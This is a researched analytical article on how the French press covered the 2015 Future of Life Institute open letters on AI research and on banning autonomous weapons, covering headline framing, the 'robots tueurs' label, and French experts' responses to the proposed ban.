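# French press coverage of the 2015 open letters on artificial intelligence and the "robots tueurs" debate

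## What did the two letters ask for, and how did the first one reach French readers?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published two open letters on artificial intelligence (AI). The signatories of the January letter asked for research into making AI systems reliable and beneficial. The signatories of the July letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. French newspapers presented the July letter as a story about "robots tueurs" (killer robots), the popular name for such weapons, and focused largely on two famous signatories, the British physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. French coverage of the January letter is much harder to trace. Many of the original articles are hard to obtain today, and some are available only as a headline, a translation or another organisation's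 summary.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several other volunteers founded FLI, which published the letters, in 2014, according to TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI*. They wanted to promote research on how AI will shape humanity's future and to assess the risks. Hawking and Musk, whose names later filled the headlines, both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as did the actor Morgan Freeman.

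### The January letter: a request for research

The January letter grew out of a private conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The future of artificial intelligence*, AI leaders and researchers from other disciplines produced a list of research priorities there on technical, legal and economic problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's notice, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), is dated 11 January and puts the number of signatories at just over 70.

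The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page, is four paragraphs and about 450 words long. The signatories began with the field's recent successes in tasks such as speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. They then described a "virtuous cycle" in which, once a technology earns money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, so investment in research grows. They concluded that AI's effect on society would probably increase, and thought it conceivable that disease and poverty could be eradicated. The letter mentions the dangers in only half a sentence, on "avoiding potential pitfalls".

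They recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are "robust and beneficial", or, more plainly, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They presented this as an expansion of the field, which until then had worked mostly on techniques that were neutral as to purpose. An attached document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), gives many examples of such research, though by no means an exhaustive list. It was later published across ten pages of AI Magazine.

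The letter has no named addressee. Since it concerns what researchers should study, its natural readers were AI researchers and their funders. On 15 January Musk, one of the signatories, announced a gift of $10 million for research grants, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons.

The early signatories were mostly specialists. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Tom Dietterich, the president of the field's main professional association; and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. FLI's page also lists Yann LeCun, the French head of Facebook's AI laboratory, among the prominent names. *Hawking and friends* (2015), published by the British technology site The Register, reported more than 150 signatories by 12 January. Its headline named the signatory the site thought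 its readers would recognise. FLI's page now gives a total of 11,251.

### The July letter: a request for a ban

FLI released the July letter on 27 July 2015. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, presented it the next day at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The letter has four paragraphs, like the January letter, and is almost exactly the same length, but it asks for a ban and has no research document attached.

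Walsh reprinted the whole letter in The Conversation. It opens by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that can search for and kill people who meet certain pre-set criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions, so the request did not cover the armed drones that readers knew from the news. The request was also narrower than the definition, because the signatories wanted to ban only "offensive" autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and they defined neither phrase.

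The letter on autonomous weapons argued that AI had reached a point where such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. If any major military power pushed ahead with them, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and eventually terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find them well suited to assassination or to killing members of one ethnic group.

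The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so, because a public backlash could deprive society of AI's future benefits. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

The signatories addressed one counter-argument, that machines would spare soldiers' lives. They granted the point but replied that an army with fewer casualties to fear would go to war more readily. Their premise that the materials are cheap raises a harder problem, because if anyone can build these weapons from ordinary parts, a treaty will be difficult to enforce, above all against the terrorists they mention. Walsh took this up in The Conversation, where he conceded that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. He based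 his case on the 1998 protocol against blinding lasers. The technology still exists, in eye surgery for instance, but no arms manufacturer sells the weapon. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons would work the same way, forcing terrorists to develop their own while letting conventional armies keep their defensive systems. His argument is reasonable for arms dealers and regular armies but weaker for a weapon that an amateur could assemble, and his example of the car comes close to that.

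The letter was intended for the United Nations, although its text does not mention the organisation. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) described it as an open letter to the UN, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that its purpose was to "help move the UN talks along".

The number of signatures rose within days. Walsh's article reported more than 1,000 researchers as signatories, while Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), dated 29 July, reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), the signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, as well as DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues. The Campaign also observed that much of the media attention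 had gone to Musk, Hawking, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Tallinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

### What French readers had already heard

Musk and Hawking were already associated with the dangers of AI when the January letter appeared. On 24 October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and suggested national or international oversight. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* records that he also compared AI developers to a man in a story who is sure he can control the demon he summons. The French technology site Numerama covered his warnings three days later. According to a summary of the article in *Elon Musk artificial intelligence a threat to humanity* (2014), by the French bioethics press review Gènéthique, the journalist thought that Musk's fears raised "genuine questions".

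Hawking gave his own warning on 2 December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked him about the new version of the software he used to communicate. He answered that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said such a system would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who disagreed and believed that humans would remain in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

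Le Monde reported the interview on 3 December, in an article that IHU (2014), a Brazilian institute, translated into Portuguese. The translation includes no dissenting view. It opens with Hawking's warning and a comparison to the *Terminator* films, quotes him at length, and ends with his fondness for his robotic voice. The opening follows, almost clause for clause, a London dispatch from Agence France-Presse (AFP) that is available in Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). The same story ran in L'Express, Sciences et Avenir and Sud Ouest, which Gènéthique's *Hawking* (2014) lists as its sources, but the list doesn't show how each outlet covered it.

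AFP soon published expert replies to Hawking, which Le Monde's article had lacked. Its feature of 6 December, *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), reported that the experts interviewed were divided. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at the University of Lausanne, was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had said what she had been saying for years. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, did not think the danger was immediate but expected machines eventually to surpass human intelligence, with "significant existential risks". Both French specialists disagreed with Hawking. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said there was "no data to back" Hawking's prediction of a technology that would develop separately from humans. Mathieu Lafourcade, who works on language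 processing at the University of Montpellier, found the warning "a little apocalyptic" and pointed out that machines already beat people at chess without being more intelligent than them.

In a Spanish version with a Paris dateline, which the Dominican site ensegundos.do published as *La inteligencia artificial acabara remplazando a la humanidad* (2014), Ganascia makes a different argument, that the danger lies mainly in humans who would use these technologies to subjugate other humans. The two objections are compatible, since a person can doubt that machines will escape control and still worry about who controls them. But someone who read only the English version would have taken him simply for a sceptic. Lafourcade also sounds less relaxed in the Spanish version, where he imagines a future in which a machine proposes solutions that people cannot understand and will have to trust.

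### The January letter in the French press

AFP reported the January letter on 12 January 2015, in an English dispatch that Phys.org carried as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). The Malaysian newspaper version shows that it was datelined Miami. The dispatch presents the letter as a call for research, though its first sentence is more alarmed, saying that the signatories want a renewed focus on safety and ethics "to prevent dangers to society". It names three signatories, Hawking, Tallinn and Musk, but no AI researchers, and identifies the specialists only by employers such as Harvard, Google and IBM. The three quotations that follow all come from the letter's passage on AI's progress and benefits.

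The dispatch then lists concerns that it attributes to the letter's signatories: automatic weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for self-driving cars, and loss of control over AI systems. None of these is in the letter's four paragraphs. AFP presumably took them from the attached research priorities. This brought weapons into the story six months before FLI published a letter about them.

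Newspapers could make an agency text like this more alarming without changing its wording. The Malaysian version, The Star's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), added a caption, in words that were not AFP's, about "preventing a dystopian future" and about fears that unfettered AI might be a real threat to humanity.

It is unclear whether French editors did anything similar. No French-language article on the January letter has come to light, whether in Le Monde, Le Figaro, Libération, Les Echos or the technology press. This is weak evidence that they ignored it, because web searches return very few French newspaper pages from the period, and AFP may well have issued a French version that subscribers printed. FLI's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists thirteen outlets that had covered the letter, none of them French, but it calls the list a sample, so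 it adds only faint evidence that the French press did not cover the letter. The nearest French item is a column published by Atlantico on 31 January, *Pourquoi l'intelligence artificielle est une bonne nouvelle* (2015), labelled "N'ayons pas peur" (let us not be afraid). Only the headline is available, and it does not establish that the columnist had the letter in mind.

The letter also came out four days after the attack on the satirical newspaper Charlie Hebdo in Paris, on the day of the mass marches that followed. No source connects the attacks with the coverage of the letter.

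Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) soon criticized the English-language coverage. It accused CNET and BBC News of making a text that was "not ominous at all" sound threatening, and journalists in general of quoting the same two non-specialists, Musk and Hawking. AFP's dispatch can also be criticized for relying on those two names, but much less for its tone.

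A later report on military robots from the École de guerre économique (EGE), a Paris school of economic intelligence, probably confuses the two letters. *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre* holds that two documents imposed the term "robots tueurs" on the French debate: a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, and the 2015 open letter that called on researchers to study AI's effects on society. That description fits the January letter, but that letter does not mention weapons, so the claim about the term makes sense only for the July letter.

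### France and the Geneva meetings

Governments were discussing autonomous weapons before FLI published anything on them, and France had helped to start the discussion. Benoît Georges, a journalist at the business daily Les Echos, recounted this history in an article published in English as Gulf News' *Should we ban killer robots of the future?*. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called on all countries to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and estimated that such weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, a far longer forecast than the July letter's "years, not decades". Heyns then argued for a moratorium until states had agreed on a legal framework, as Gènéthique's *Openletter from experts protesting against autonomous weapon systems* (2015) notes. The first UN meeting on the subject took place in Geneva in May 2014, at the request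 of the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel. Diplomats used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (SALA in French), while campaigners and newspapers used "killer robots".

States met again in Geneva in April 2015 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also covers blinding lasers. (Georges puts this meeting in May; Walsh and the Campaign both give April.) Russell and Heather Roff, an American researcher, addressed the delegates and later signed the July letter. The meeting ended without consensus, which Georges attributes to countries defining autonomous weapons differently. Peter Asaro, an American academic who co-founded a committee for robot arms control, suggested to Georges that a ban could avoid this problem by covering any system, whatever its form, that can aim and fire "without real human supervision". Asaro doubted that a treaty would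 come in time. He said that if the UN needed another two or three years, the most advanced countries would already have sophisticated systems and might not want to sign.

The July letter included a one-sentence definition, something governments had failed to agree on three months earlier. The states in the Convention were next due to decide on 13 November 2015, again by consensus, whether to continue the talks.

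## How did French newspapers report the July letter?

French coverage of the July letter is much easier to trace than coverage of the January letter, because campaigners collected the articles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles from 10 July to 25 August 2015. Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, compiled the list and counted 594 articles in English, 326 in Spanish, 180 in French and 66 in German. Each French entry gives only a headline and a web address, so the list is good evidence of how editors worded their headlines but not of what the articles said.

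Judging by the web addresses, about 135 of the 180 entries come from France and its overseas territories, and about 45 from Belgium, Switzerland, Québec, Luxembourg, Monaco and North Africa. The list's German section includes an irrelevant item about an anti-fascist group that had uncovered an arms deal, presumably because Pattillo relied on keyword searches and the headline contains the German words for "autonomous" and "weapon". He also missed Le Monde's *Encadrons l'usage des robots tueurs* (2015), an opinion column of 18 August that begins with the letter. The coverage was brief. The dates visible in the French addresses run from 27 July to 6 August, and nearly all are in July.

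### One dispatch, 49 headlines

Of the 180 entries, 49 have the same headline, *"Robots tueurs": des milliers de scientifiques réclament leur interdiction* ("Killer robots": thousands of scientists demand a ban on them). It came from the news agency AFP, whose initials appear in the web addresses of several copies, including those of the magazines Challenges and Sciences et Avenir. News agencies sell their dispatches to subscribers, who can print them unchanged, and on 29 July many did. Le Point, La Croix, Le Parisien and Libération ran this one, as did local papers in Picardy, the Pyrenees, Martinique and Réunion. Some copies may have been published without an editor's involvement. The web addresses of the copies in five regional papers, including Le Populaire and Le Berry républicain, end in the same article number, and the Belgian papers La Libre and DH filed the text under a heading for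 agency dispatches.

Eleven of the 49 entries are from outside France, and a few outlets appear twice. But AFP probably accounts for more than 49 entries. Seven others, all from outlets outside mainland France, have the same headline with the words reordered. Another four carry a separate AFP story about an expert's warning of "dérives militaires" (military abuses) of AI. Including these would bring the total to 60, or a third of the list. The number of articles is therefore a better measure of how widely outlets republished AFP's dispatches than of how many French journalists looked into the letter.

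Only the headline of the French dispatch is available. AFP also issued two dispatches in English on 28 July, and the Space War page of AFP's *No sci-fi joke* (2015) reproduces both. The shorter one, from Paris, consists mostly of quotations from the letter. It omits the letter's main point, that the signatories wanted a ban, and presents a sentence about making battlefields safer as the letter's conclusion. The longer one, from Buenos Aires, reports the call for a ban, explains how these weapons differ from drones, and covers the signatories' argument about casualties.

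Both English dispatches attribute the letter to around 1,000 "technology chiefs", a poor description of signatories who were mostly AI and robotics researchers. The French headline more accurately calls them scientists and puts their number in the thousands, which may not be an exaggeration. On 28 July the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported more than 3,000 signatories, but it counted researchers, scientists and "related professionals" together. FLI counted some 1,700 researchers a day later, so AFP's "thousands" was a little early if it meant AI specialists, but probably correct if it meant scientists of every kind.

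The Buenos Aires dispatch quoted two experts under the subheading "Threat or not?". AFP described Toby Walsh as "a touch more moderate" because he had said that people can use any technology for good or evil. It did not mention that Walsh had helped to present the letter and was arguing publicly for the ban, so readers would have thought that one of its main advocates was partly sceptical.

The real sceptic was Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, who said the worries could be overstated. He told AFP that Hawking thought "we are closing in on the Apocalypse with robots" and that AI would end up competing with human intelligence. This responds to Hawking's warnings of the previous year and has little to do with the letter, which was about an arms race. But Rodriguez then said that "we are far from making killer military robots", which contradicts the letter,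 whose signatories thought such weapons feasible within years. AFP gave no technical argument for either view.

The dispatch ends with legal background, including the ban on blinding lasers and a 2012 US government decision to require human control of automated weapons for ten years. It also says the governments' talks began "last May", which many readers would have taken to mean May 2015 rather than May 2014.

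AFP also wrote that the automated killing machine made famous by the *Terminator* films was moving quickly from science fiction to reality "according to the scientists". The scientists had predicted that the weapons would soon be feasible, but the comparison with the films was AFP's own. In Phys.org's copy of *No sci-fi joke* (2015), one photo caption says that the films popularised the idea that AI and killer robots could end humanity, and another says that Hawking had called AI a threat to mankind, although the July letter does not discuss human extinction.

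### Scientists, celebrities and "robots tueurs"

Only 29 of the 180 French headlines, about one in six, name Hawking, Musk or both, which is fewer than the reputation of the coverage suggests. L'Express had "Hawking, Musk et plus de 1000 chercheurs contre les 'robots tueurs'", and the technology site Ubergizmo had "Elon Musk et Stephen Hawking veulent bannir les robots tueurs". Another 41 refer to scientists or researchers without naming any, such as Europe 1's "Des scientifiques pour l'interdiction des 'robots tueurs'" and a similar headline in the Journal de Montréal. With AFP's 49, that makes 90 headlines, half of the list, that present unnamed scientists as the news. Many of the remaining 61 are about the weapons and mention no signatories.

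By contrast, 36 of the first 45 entries in the English section name Hawking or Musk, though nine of these are about a question-and-answer session Hawking was holding on Reddit. The comparison is imperfect because the 45 entries are mostly from technology and general news sites on the first day, before the agencies' headlines had spread. But it suggests that AFP's choice of headline did much to keep the two names out of French headlines.

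On 5 August, an anonymous robotics researcher complained that the major media, including Le Monde, had linked the letter mainly to celebrities. The complaint appeared in *Sur la lettre ouverte des chercheurs en Intelligence Artificielle et Robotique*, on the website of the far-left group Tendance CLAIRE. The researcher credited the letter's success among scientists to people such as Stuart Russell and Noel Sharkey, who had been raising the alarm for years. The complaint is exaggerated for French headlines in general but may be truer of the articles, since both of AFP's English dispatches open with Hawking and Wozniak. The researcher also argued that newspapers in the Western powers could safely promote the letter because it exempted the drones those powers were already using. This explanation is hard to test, and the researcher offered no evidence about how any editor had decided.

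About 137 of the 180 headlines use the term "robots tueurs" or an English equivalent. Roughly 90 of those put it in quotation marks, as AFP did, which signals that the term is someone else's. Outside AFP's 49 copies, editors were about evenly divided on whether to use quotation marks. La Croix used them in "Faut-il s'inquiéter du développement de « robots tueurs » ?" (should we worry about the development of "killer robots"?), while the news site Mediapart omitted them in "Les experts sonnent l'alarme contre les robots tueurs" (experts sound the alarm against killer robots).

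The term "robots tueurs" (killer robots) was not new, and the letter's signatories had not used it. Theatrum Belli's *Drones et killer robots*, a notice for a French book, describes "killer robots" as the catchier name that opponents of these weapons had given them. In France, the philosopher and jurist Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer had used "robots tueurs", in quotation marks, in the full title of *Terminator Ethics* (2014), which is a question about whether to ban them. In the text he used the diplomats' term, SALA. In a column that Le Monde printed on 18 August, he wrote that killer robots had claimed no victims but had at least set off a "panique médiatique" (media panic).

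The list gives some support to the idea of a media rush, since it has 180 articles in French, nearly three times the German total. It gives less evidence of panic. The most common type of headline plainly states who was asking for what, and 16 others are phrased as questions, among them Marianne's "Bientôt des 'robots tueurs' en zone de guerre ?" (soon "killer robots" in war zones?) and RTL's "Faut-il interdire les robots tueurs ?" (should we ban killer robots?). But the term "robots tueurs" made the request less clear, because it conveys none of the limits the signatories set on the ban and suggests a walking machine more readily than the armed quadcopter they gave as an example.

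Only 14 headlines use the letter's own term, "armes autonomes" (autonomous weapons), or a close variant such as "armes létales autonomes". The business daily La Tribune used it in "Intelligence artificielle : des spécialistes demandent l'interdiction des armes autonomes", and the computing sites Silicon and Developpez.com also used it. Most of the other outlets that did so are technology sites too, whose readers perhaps had less need for a catchy phrase.

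Film references are rarer still, with five headlines mentioning *Terminator* or Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in those films. Futura-Sciences ran "Hawking, Musk et Tegmark contre Terminator", and the science-fiction site SyFantasy called for stopping Skynet before anyone created it. The public broadcaster's site Francetvinfo asked sceptically whether an invasion of killer robots worthy of *Terminator* was "vraiment possible" (really possible). Judging by AFP's English text, the comparison was probably more common inside the articles, but the list cannot confirm this.

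### The national papers

Le Monde was among the first French papers to report the letter, on 27 July. The article's web address contains the words "Hawking, Musk et Chomsky réclament l'interdiction des armes autonomes", but the headline that appears to match it in the list is "Stephen Hawking et Elon Musk réclament l'interdiction des « robots tueurs »". News sites often generate the address from the first version of a headline, so an editor probably removed Chomsky's name and the technical term after publication. The news site Rue89 used the two terms the other way round, with "robots tueurs" in the address and a quotation calling for a ban on "armes autonomes" as the headline.

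Morgane Tual's article for Le Monde is unavailable, but Gènéthique published a summary that credits it. The summary describes the signatories as mostly specialists in AI and robotics, and mentions Hawking and Musk in a single sentence. It explains what FLI is, sets out the signatories' arguments about an arms race and a public backlash, and notes that they did not oppose AI as such. It also covers the UN talks and a human rights organisation's complaint that no one would be legally responsible for what killer robots did. If the summary follows Tual closely, people who read past the headline got a fairly full account, with little emphasis on the celebrities. But Gènéthique may have selected or added material to suit its interest in bioethics.

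Libération has six entries, more than any other national daily. Three date from 28 July: "Robots tueurs, carnage mécanique" (killer robots, mechanical carnage), "Intelligence artificielle, danger réel ?" (artificial intelligence, a real danger?), and a piece whose title quotes the letter's phrase about a third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms. All three are in the economics section and have close article numbers, so they were probably parts of one feature. The next day the paper added AFP's dispatch, a video on how American television had covered the petition, and an interview with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. Only the headlines of the other five are available, so it is unclear what kind of article ran under the lurid "carnage mécanique".

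Pattillo includes only one Le Figaro article, an opinion piece by the philosopher Robert Redeker. He missed a column in Le Monde, so he may also have missed news reports in Le Figaro.

For several other outlets, too, only the headlines are available. L'Express published three articles, one on Hawking, Musk and the researchers, one on its business site about why scientists were worried, and one on science fiction that soldiers ought to read. RFI, the French international radio station, took Hawking's side in its headline, "Robots tueurs: pourquoi Hawking a raison d'avoir peur" (Killer robots: why Hawking is right to be afraid). France 24 named no one in its headline and described military AI as the target of an "attaque en règle" (an all-out attack).

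Coverage varied even within the newsroom of Euronews, the multilingual broadcaster based in Lyon. Its French headline had scientists demanding a ban on "robots tueurs", while its German one had thousands of researchers warning of a new kind of warfare. The English edition's *Artificial Intelligence: genuine concern, or fearmongering?* (2015) began with "dozens of prominent scientists" warning the public about the danger of AI, and didn't explain until the second sentence that they were worried about weapons. Someone who stopped after the first sentence would have thought the letter was about AI in general, which was closer to Hawking's 2014 interview than to anything FLI had published.

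In July, Les Echos presented the letter in its headline as a warning from "des grands noms de la tech" (big names in tech). Benoît Georges returned to the subject months later and went much further, in an article that Gulf News published in English. He also began with Musk, Hawking and Chomsky, but by his third paragraph he had moved on from them, remarking that the letter "had the merit of publicising a debate" that had occupied diplomats, the defence industry and campaigners for years without much effect.

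Georges first described existing systems. The American company iRobot, best known for its vacuum cleaners, had developed a machine called Ariel in 1996 to find and destroy mines, and air defence systems were largely automated. Neither was meant to put human lives in danger, he wrote, and the air defences were not yet entirely autonomous. The worry was that someone might design systems specifically to kill without supervision.

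He then turned to the law and what he considered the main problem, responsibility. Existing defence systems kept a human in the loop. If fully autonomous ones replaced them, armies might escape liability, and war crimes could increase with no one to bring before an international court. AFP's long dispatch doesn't mention this problem, although Le Monde had raised it in July, according to Gènéthique's summary.

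Georges also gave the case for the weapons. Steve Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, had argued on CBS that robots "aren't scared" and do not act out of madness or rage. Peter Asaro, the campaigner for robot arms control, replied that a machine might well be more efficient at aiming and shooting, but that soldiers also consider the context and judge whether civilian lives are at risk. Groves had in mind the atrocities that frightened or angry soldiers commit, while Asaro was concerned with the mistakes of a machine that does not understand what it sees. Georges did not try to settle which would kill more people, and there was little evidence on the question at the time. But he gave an argument for each side, which AFP's dispatch had not.

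## Who signed in France, and what did French researchers and columnists answer?

Yann LeCun is the only French researcher named on both letters in the lists still available. He signed the first as head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the second as a professor at New York University and Facebook's director of AI research, so he gave no French affiliation on either. *Autonomous Weapons*, the copy of the July letter on the American site Portside, lists him ninth among the researchers.

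Laurent Orseau, a French researcher at Google DeepMind, signed the January letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). On 11 January, CSER named him among the Google staff who had joined DeepMind's founders in signing. AI Magazine printed the letter with about 110 of the earliest signatories in order of signing, and Orseau is 24th. The list includes people at institutions in Spain, Germany and Slovakia, but nobody at a French one. Thousands of people signed later, so this absence probably reflects who was in touch with FLI in early January more than what French researchers thought.

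The July letter is harder to check. Portside's copy, made when the letter had 15,178 signatories, lists only twelve of the 2,274 researchers among them. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) now has 34,378 signatures. Researchers at French laboratories may well be among the signatories, but none has been identified. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted, but did not name, 21 DeepMind employees who signed with Demis Hassabis. Orseau could be one of them.

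None of the 180 French headlines collected by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) names a French signatory, but WIRED's German edition ran a headline announcing that a German professor had also signed "Elon Musk's letter". The longer French texts available, such as AFP's *No sci-fi joke* and Benoît Georges's article, don't mention a French signatory either. LeCun would have been an obvious local angle for a French editor, and some of the articles now missing may have named him. When 116 robotics and AI specialists wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons in August 2017, the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) listed the French humanoid robot maker Aldebaran Robotics among the firms whose founders or executives had signed.

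### Ganascia and the laws of war

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who had called Hawking's warning "over the top" in December 2014, was the French researcher who did make a headline. Libération interviewed him on 29 July 2015 under the headline "On ne peut pas mettre les lois de la guerre dans une machine" (you cannot put the laws of war into a machine). If that is true, it is a good reason not to let a machine choose whom to kill, but only the headline is available, so it is unclear whether Ganascia was for or against the ban.

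Ganascia set out his full position three years later in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), written with Catherine Tessier of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware. The paper examines the July letter line by line. All three shared the signatories' unease but thought the science did not support a ban.

They objected first to the term "killer robot" because it suggests a machine that intends to kill. They pointed out that nobody speaks of a "killer missile". Their complaint is fair when applied to the press, but not when applied to the letter.

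They next objected to the word "autonomous". They defined autonomy as a machine's capability to function independently of another agent, human or machine, while "exhibiting non-trivial behaviors in complex, dynamic, unpredictable environments". They wrote that autonomous weapons in a broad sense had existed for some time, such as laser-guided missiles that lock onto a target. They recognised that the signatories meant weapons that would find whatever fitted a rule written in advance, whereas soldiers had for centuries aimed at a particular target. But they found the word too vague to legislate on, because it could cover a machine that reacts to a preset signal as well as one that searches an area for a preset type of target. They preferred to ask which functions an army hands over to software, since automatic identification and targeting were more sensitive than automatic navigation, which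 had troubled nobody.

They also noticed that the letter's definition was a shortened version of one in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which also includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. The signatories' best defence is that they gave examples of weapons that did and did not fit their definition, and wanted to ban only those "beyond meaningful human control". Such a ban probably wouldn't cover most supervised weapons. But they did not define the phrase, so the complaint about vagueness is still largely justified.

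### Would the weapons work?

The main disagreement was about whether anyone could build such weapons soon. Ganascia and colleagues argued that a weapon able to handle complex situations would need a mathematical description of its surroundings and of the actions open to it. It would have to recognise what its sensors detected, then check its actions against humanitarian law, which requires discrimination (distinguishing military targets from civilians) and proportionality (using force in proportion to its purpose). Neither is easy to turn into a formula. Existing software could match a radar signal or an image with a database of tanks and missile batteries, but could not tell whether civilians were nearby.

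They thought machine learning would not solve this, because if people looking at photographs cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war, a machine given the same photographs will not learn to either. They concluded that these difficulties would delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

The argument is convincing for weapons that comply with the law, but the signatories thought deployment feasible "practically if not legally" and feared users with no regard for the law. Someone planning a massacre does not need a machine that can recognise a civilian. Ganascia and his co-authors almost conceded this when they remarked that people who wage dirty wars may not care much about precision. They also criticised the letter's quadcopter example, observing that a criterion such as "target is moving" requires no AI, but this suggests how easily someone could build a crude, indiscriminate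 version.

Their argument was stronger when they disputed that autonomous weapons would be "ideal" for assassinations or for killing members of one ethnic group. Both tasks require selecting people, and they saw no evidence that the new weapons would do this better than existing drones did. They cited leaked documents on American drone strikes, which showed how hard it was to identify individuals from large amounts of data. The signatories could reply that a warlord might care more about low cost than accuracy, but low cost would probably make such weapons more common without making them more precise.

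Ganascia and his colleagues also thought two of the letter's predictions were hard to reconcile. The signatories expected a race among major powers, and they expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". But a weapon that only rich states can afford to develop will not soon be cheap enough for everyone. Nuclear weapons set off an arms race, and still only a few states acquired them. The letter answers that autonomous weapons need no rare materials. A state could pay for the development and others could then copy the result. Ganascia and his colleagues weakened their own objection by accepting that this might happen with some weapons, and by adding that civilian technology companies were by then often ahead of military ones.

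Ganascia and his colleagues disputed the letter's parallel with chemists and biologists. They pointed out that French and German chemists had developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that public horror at their use, rather than the scientists, had led to the ban. The letter says only that chemists and biologists "have broadly supported" the treaties, which can be true of later generations. The three also rejected the comparison with gunpowder and nuclear arms, because autonomy increases the distance between soldier and target but does not add firepower. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier account, in which the new element was the way a target is chosen, not range.

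Finally, they thought the request redundant. They wrote that "there is a ban", referring to the American directive, which they described as a ten-year moratorium, and that states were "not racing ahead" to deploy offensive autonomous weapons. But the directive binds only the American armed forces, and by the critics' own account it allows autonomous weapons to apply some kinds of non-lethal force. The signatories were asking for a rule that would bind everyone. The critics did consider whether a small chance of catastrophe might justify such a rule anyway, and answered with a passage from *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who saw no grounds for halting AI research over speculative dangers. The July letter did not ask anyone to halt AI research, and Wallach had signed the January one.

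A concern about scientists' credibility was behind all this. The letter's title attributes it to "AI & Robotics Researchers", and the three did not want the public to think that the whole field agreed. They believed that scientists who speak as a community should claim only what their knowledge fully supports.

### Rules instead of a ban

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer opposed a ban for almost the opposite reason. In his column of 18 August in Le Monde, he accepted that a robot would have trouble distinguishing civilians from combatants, but argued that it need only do better than soldiers, who often break humanitarian law too. He added that a robot has no instinct for self-preservation, feels neither fear nor hatred, and might make nearby soldiers behave better by recording them. If such weapons could make war less destructive, he thought it would be immoral not to use them. Ganascia and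 colleagues called a similar argument by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin "suspect", because nobody knew how to program the rules the robot was supposed to follow.

Jeangène Vilmer avoided part of that problem by restricting the weapons' use. A machine that attacks only tanks or anti-aircraft batteries, in places with few civilians, does not need to recognise a civilian. He also wanted it to stop and request instructions from its commanders in cases of doubt, and he wanted people to be able to disable its firing remotely. Under his last condition, armies would use it only where humans could not decide for themselves, for instance because communications had failed. But without communications, commanders could neither instruct the machine nor disable it, so the conditions conflict in the situation where he thought the weapon most justified.

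De Boisboissel (2016), an engineer at the research centre of Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, proposed a stricter version in *Response to the Open Letter Calling for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons*. He wanted the weapon to stop firing automatically if it lost contact with its operator. A trained officer would have to activate it for a limited time and area, and a black box would record every decision to fire. He ruled out using it in cities, where targets are too hard to tell apart. He would have allowed autonomous firing mainly against attacks too fast or too numerous for humans to handle, and gave the example of the Phalanx gun that protects American warships from missiles.

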